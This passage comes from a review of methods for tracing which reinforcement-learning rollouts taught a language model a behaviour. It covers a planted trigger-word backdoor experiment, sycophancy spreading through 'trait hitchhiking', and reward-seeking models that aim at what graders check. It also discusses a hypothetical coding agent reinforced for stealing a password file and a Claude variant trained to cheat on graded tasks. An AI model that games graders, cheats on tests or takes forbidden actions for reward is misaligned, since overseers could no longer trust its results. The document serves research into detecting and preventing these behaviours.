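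The scores were more clearly useful for improving training. In a simple grid game, the most harmful records tended to have wrong advantages, such as a positive advantage for a poor move. Across several games and control tasks, filtering out harmful records in every round cut the number of rounds needed to match ordinary training by 20–67%, while removing random records made training worse. When the researchers trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text, filtering removed about half of its rollouts and cut the total running time to about a quarter.

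The local approach does not cover earlier rounds. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so a record's score does not predict how the final model would differ without that record. The formula also assumes plain gradient steps, although most training of this kind uses Adam. Removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some of them, probably because the records' effects are not additive.

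### Following a rollout into later rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several of the same researchers, extend the calculation across rounds in *RL-IF*. They ask how the final model would differ if one record had been missing from one update and training had then continued, with the model writing new rollouts. If Δ is the resulting shift in the parameters, each later training step changes it to

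AΔ + BΔ₀

Here A describes how the other data shrinks or preserves the shift, as in the SOURCE method. B describes how the shift changes the model's rollouts, and Δ₀ is the shift at the start of the round, when the model wrote these rollouts.

In a game about landing a spacecraft, some records that steadied the craft looked harmful when scored over one round but helped in the long run. Single-round scores also tended to overrate actions from late in an episode. If the same is true of coding agents, these scores would overrate the final upload in a theft and underrate the steps that led to it.

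Liu and colleagues tested the scores by removing subsets of records and retraining on two simulated robots. The rank correlations between predicted and actual effects were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Leaving out B made almost no difference, which suggests that the feedback through new rollouts hardly mattered. But the test covered only two consecutive rounds, so this feedback could occur only once. The gap their theory allows grows with the number of rounds and stays small only under assumptions about the size of the training steps. The correlations are also low compared with the 0.97 reached by MAGIC, which follows one supervised training run exactly.

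In their own toxicity test with GPT-Neo, filtering with the longer-range scores reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as the single-round method. This is good evidence that the scores can improve training, but not that they can identify the source of a behaviour someone notices later.

### Filtering out flawed reasoning

Outcome rewards can reinforce bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, because the grader checks only the answer. Attribution might help with this. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) compares the gradient of each rollout with the average gradient of human-preferred worked solutions. Rollouts that push the model away from those solutions get a negative score. The method drops these and weights the rest in proportion to their scores.

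The tests covered five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using problems in mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. The method significantly outperformed the baselines in 36 of 45 comparisons. For example, Rho-1B answered 46.1% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 40.3% after ordinary PPO. Dropping half of the rollouts at random worked less well.

Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o check rollouts that reached the right answer for unfaithful reasoning, such as wrong intermediate steps, nonsense or missing calculations. Unfaithful reasoning was more common in rollouts with negative scores than in those with positive scores, so the scores contained some information about the reasoning that the reward did not. But the worked solutions gave the method extra supervision that ordinary PPO did not use at this stage, and this may account for some of the improvement.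 The method also needs examples of good behaviour, which are easier to collect for arithmetic than for an agent working alone.

### A planted behaviour with a known cause

These studies used attribution to improve training. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Amit Nautiyal instead tests whether attribution can find the rollouts that taught a model a particular behaviour. Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to reply with the nonsense word "QZXBT" to prompts containing another nonsense word, "frobnitz".

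Nautiyal first trained the model on ten supervised examples, which gave it a tendency to produce QZXBT. He then ran 1,000 steps of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several rollouts written for the same prompt. During the first 200 steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus by including QZXBT. The rollouts that earned the bonus are the known cause of the behaviour. Across three runs with different random seeds but otherwise identical settings, the final models produced QZXBT on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts.

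An earlier version of the experiment, which kept the bonus throughout training, confirmed that these rollouts mattered. Removing them and retraining lowered the rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of random rollouts changed nothing. So a particular set of rollouts was responsible for the behaviour, at least in that closely matched setting.

For the main comparison, Nautiyal gave all the rollouts in a training step the same gradient. Each method ranked the rollouts, and its score was the share of bonus rollouts among the top-ranked ones, counting as many as had earned the bonus:

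| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction (cosine) | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Best possible | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.551 |

The attribution methods did more than four times as well as chance, but ranking by gradient size (fourth row), which uses no information about QZXBT, did best with two of the three seeds. All of these methods had only separated the steps that changed the model from those that did not. Among the early steps that did change it, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. A baseline modelled on Hu and colleagues' single-round approach scored zero because it used only late rollouts, after the bonus had ended.

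### Why gradient size and fluency look like attribution

Gradient size did so well because of how GRPO normalises rewards. The algorithm subtracts a group's average reward from each rollout's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If four rollouts earn rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 3.5, so the advantages are about 1.7 for the first rollout and −0.6 for the others. Rewards of 0.08, 0, 0 and 0 give the same advantages. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

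Gradient size therefore mostly reflects how many groups in a step had unequal rewards. The planted bonus made rewards unequal, so large gradients marked the steps in which it operated. Other algorithms might not have this problem. In a run where ordinary rewards vary in every step, gradient size might not help find a planted cause.

To compare rollouts within a step, Nautiyal needed a separate gradient for each one. The training logs did not include the text, so the study used new rollouts from a checkpoint saved at step 100. By then, 82–93% of responses contained QZXBT. Responses without it were improbable under the model, so fluency, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens, was by itself a good indicator of the behaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fluency scored 0.724 for seed 2, compared with 0.669 for gradient direction.

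Nautiyal then removed the effect of fluency statistically. The target for gradient direction was the difference between two sentences that were identical except for the trigger word. The results were:

| Seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size | Direction, fresh sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 | 0.446 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 | – |

Gradient direction beat guessing with two seeds, and gradient size did so with a different two. For seed 1, the 95% confidence interval for direction's score on the first sample of rollouts was 0.548 to 0.700, which excludes the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the same checkpoint generated a new sample, the score fell to 0.526 and the interval included 0.5. The first interval was misleading because it covered variation within one sample but not between samples. Variation between training runs also makes attribution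 hard to test outside reinforcement learning, but here the result changed without any retraining.

An earlier bug shows that such a test can easily fail unnoticed. To save memory, Nautiyal's code kept only the first 65,536 numbers of each gradient. These covered about 43 entries in the model's vocabulary, and the trigger was not among them, so the scores could not have detected the behaviour.

Nautiyal turned these problems into a checklist for attribution in reinforcement learning:

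- compare the method with a ranking by gradient size alone
- work out the best and the chance scores before deciding what counts as success
- check that the saved gradients cover the parameters and tokens involved in the behaviour
- build the target from places where the behaviour really occurs
- compare the method with fluency, and control for fluency
- repeat the test with several training seeds and several samples of rollouts

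Most of the list applies to any gradient method, and few of the studies of supervised training would pass every item on it. The experiment is small, with one 1.5-billion-parameter model, one algorithm and one made-up word. It did not test TRAK or TracIn on separate rollouts, and it did not include EK-FAC or *RL-IF*. The planted behaviour was far easier to trace than sycophancy, because a search for "QZXBT" in the early rollouts would have found almost all the right answers. Failure on such an easy case is discouraging, but the result covers only particular methods under one set of conditions.

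### Tracing a habit to a reward

Examining the reward may be more useful than examining the rollouts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a successful investigation of this kind, which concerned the company's models mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common in those responses as in others.

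OpenAI's researchers compared reinforcement learning rollouts that mentioned these creatures with rollouts for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the rollouts that mentioned them received higher rewards under the Nerdy personality's reward signal. As mentions increased in responses with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. Some rollouts had also entered the supervised training data for later models, which extended the feedback loop from one model to the next. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

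The researchers grouped rollouts by whether they showed the habit and looked for the reward that scored the two groups differently, so they didn't have to rank individual rollouts. This evidence is weaker than a retraining test because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data at the same time. The search was also easy because the habit involved a specific word, "goblin".

A reward can also strengthen a trait that it doesn't favour at all. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this "trait hitchhiking" in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Let s measure how strongly a response shows a trait, and let ω be the factor by which one update changes the probability of that response. The average level of the trait then changes by

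Cov(ω, s)

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If 10% of responses flatter the user and an update makes those responses 5% more likely on average, the share rises to 10.5%. This can happen even if only correct answers are rewarded, provided that flattering responses are correct more often than others.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and training rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the training hints were right, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in the tests. The cause was a correlation between hints and correct answers across all the rollouts. No single rollout was faulty, since each reward went to a right answer.

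The equation doesn't replace attribution. Its ω comes from comparing the model before and after the update, so it shows that the probability of flattering responses went up, but not which rollouts raised it. However, Soubki and colleagues can measure the covariance after every update, which could show when a trait grew and so narrow the search for those rollouts.

Hitchhiking has been suggested as a mechanism for emergent misalignment, and some evidence fits this. Nautiyal, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reinforcement learning can amplify emergent misalignment from harmless rewards* that harmless rewards can strengthen misalignment. Their model needed a warm-up of about 100 supervised examples before GRPO could teach it the behaviour. The planted trigger also needed a warm-up. Reinforcement can only strengthen what a model sometimes does, so the warm-up examples are part of the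 cause.

### Long tasks with one reward at the end

In the usual set-up for tasks with checkable answers, described in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025), the reward is 1 at the last step if the result is correct and 0 in every other case. Training then strengthens every step of a successful rollout. The Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* points out that a rollout that reached the answer by cheating is reinforced as much as an honest one.

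Suppose a coding agent steals a password file in 100 of 1,000 rollouts. It passes the final test in 60% of the rollouts with a theft and 50% of the others, so the average reward is 0.51. Each of the 60 theft rollouts that pass has an advantage of 0.49, and each of the 40 that fail has an advantage of −0.51. Together, the passing ones push the agent towards theft by 29.4 and the failing ones push it away by 20.4, which leaves a net push of 9 towards theft.

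An attribution method would rank the 60 successful thefts at the top, and in one sense this is correct, because deleting them would leave only the 40 failures, which discourage theft. But the successful and unsuccessful thefts might look the same, and the agent learns to steal only because of a difference of ten percentage points, which can't be seen in any single rollout. The agent would also commit more thefts in the next round, so someone would have to repeat the deletion after each round. A developer who can recognise the thefts could more simply penalise them in the reward.

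### Scoring single tokens and steps

Whole rollouts may be too coarse a unit for tracing. In Nautiyal's experiment, the gradient of the trigger token alone did align with the behaviour. Its cosine similarity to a target built from real responses was 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 for the three seeds. The alignment also depended on the target's context. The similarities were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111 when Nautiyal built the target by placing QZXBT at the start of a reply.

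This result is weaker than it may seem. Nautiyal compares the gradient for writing a word with the gradient for writing the same word elsewhere, so some similarity is expected. The model also uses the same parameters to read and write the word, which may increase the similarity. Nautiyal did not remove any tokens and retrain the model, and calls the finding a lead rather than a validated method.

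Token-level scoring has worked better for facts learned in supervised training. But *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* notes that a token's score is not the effect of deleting that token, because the model's activations at that point also reflect the preceding text. When the researchers removed ordinary documents and retrained, keeping only the top ten tokens changed the result by at most six percentage points, sometimes for the worse. They tested only single-token answers and warn that long rollouts involve dependencies that such tests miss.

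*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) instead compares the probability of each training token under two updated versions of the model. This can show which phrases in an example matter. But the score is an absolute difference, so it cannot show whether a token encourages or discourages a behaviour.

For agents, a step such as a command is a more natural unit than a token. Hu and colleagues already scored single actions in games, where they could also check an action's advantage by playing on from that point many times. The same check on an agent would take a lot of compute. With eight continuations per step, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, which is too large to detect the ten-point benefit of the theft. Reducing the error to 5 points takes 100 continuations per step, or 5,000 for a rollout of 50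 steps.

A process reward model, which grades each step of a solution, would take less computation. Shu and colleagues tried one made for mathematics. It did about as well as their method on mathematics problems but failed on physics and everyday reasoning.

Both approaches estimate how much a step contributed to the reward, which is different from how much training on it changed the model. If a theft did not help the agent pass the test, it contributed nothing to the reward, but training on that successful rollout still makes the theft more likely. An investigator would need the step's gradient as well as its contribution to the reward, and no published study seems to have tested this combination on a long task performed by a language-model agent.

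### Strategies that work everywhere

Some strategies, such as working out what the grader checks and aiming for that, earn rewards in almost any task. Suppose developers divide 1,000 rollouts equally among 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced in 100 rollouts, while a strategy that works in all of them can be reinforced in all 1,000. If the same rollouts are divided among 100 environments, the trick can be reinforced in only 10. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that widely applicable patterns of thought may be reinforced in more circumstances.

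*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out much rarer than other strategies and still become dominant if the training is varied enough. The mathematical framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) similarly predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

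*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes tests on four checkpoints from a real training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers taught each checkpoint that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later checkpoints acted more in line with the grader's preferences. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning encourages reward-seeking, but the researchers did not test whether variety was the reason.

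The cause of a strategy learned this way would be spread across many environments, so deleting a few of them would not remove the strategy. Experimenting on a whole class of environments is more practical. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary version on tasks unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. The researchers had chosen the environments as a group, so they could attribute the cheating to the group but not to any one environment.
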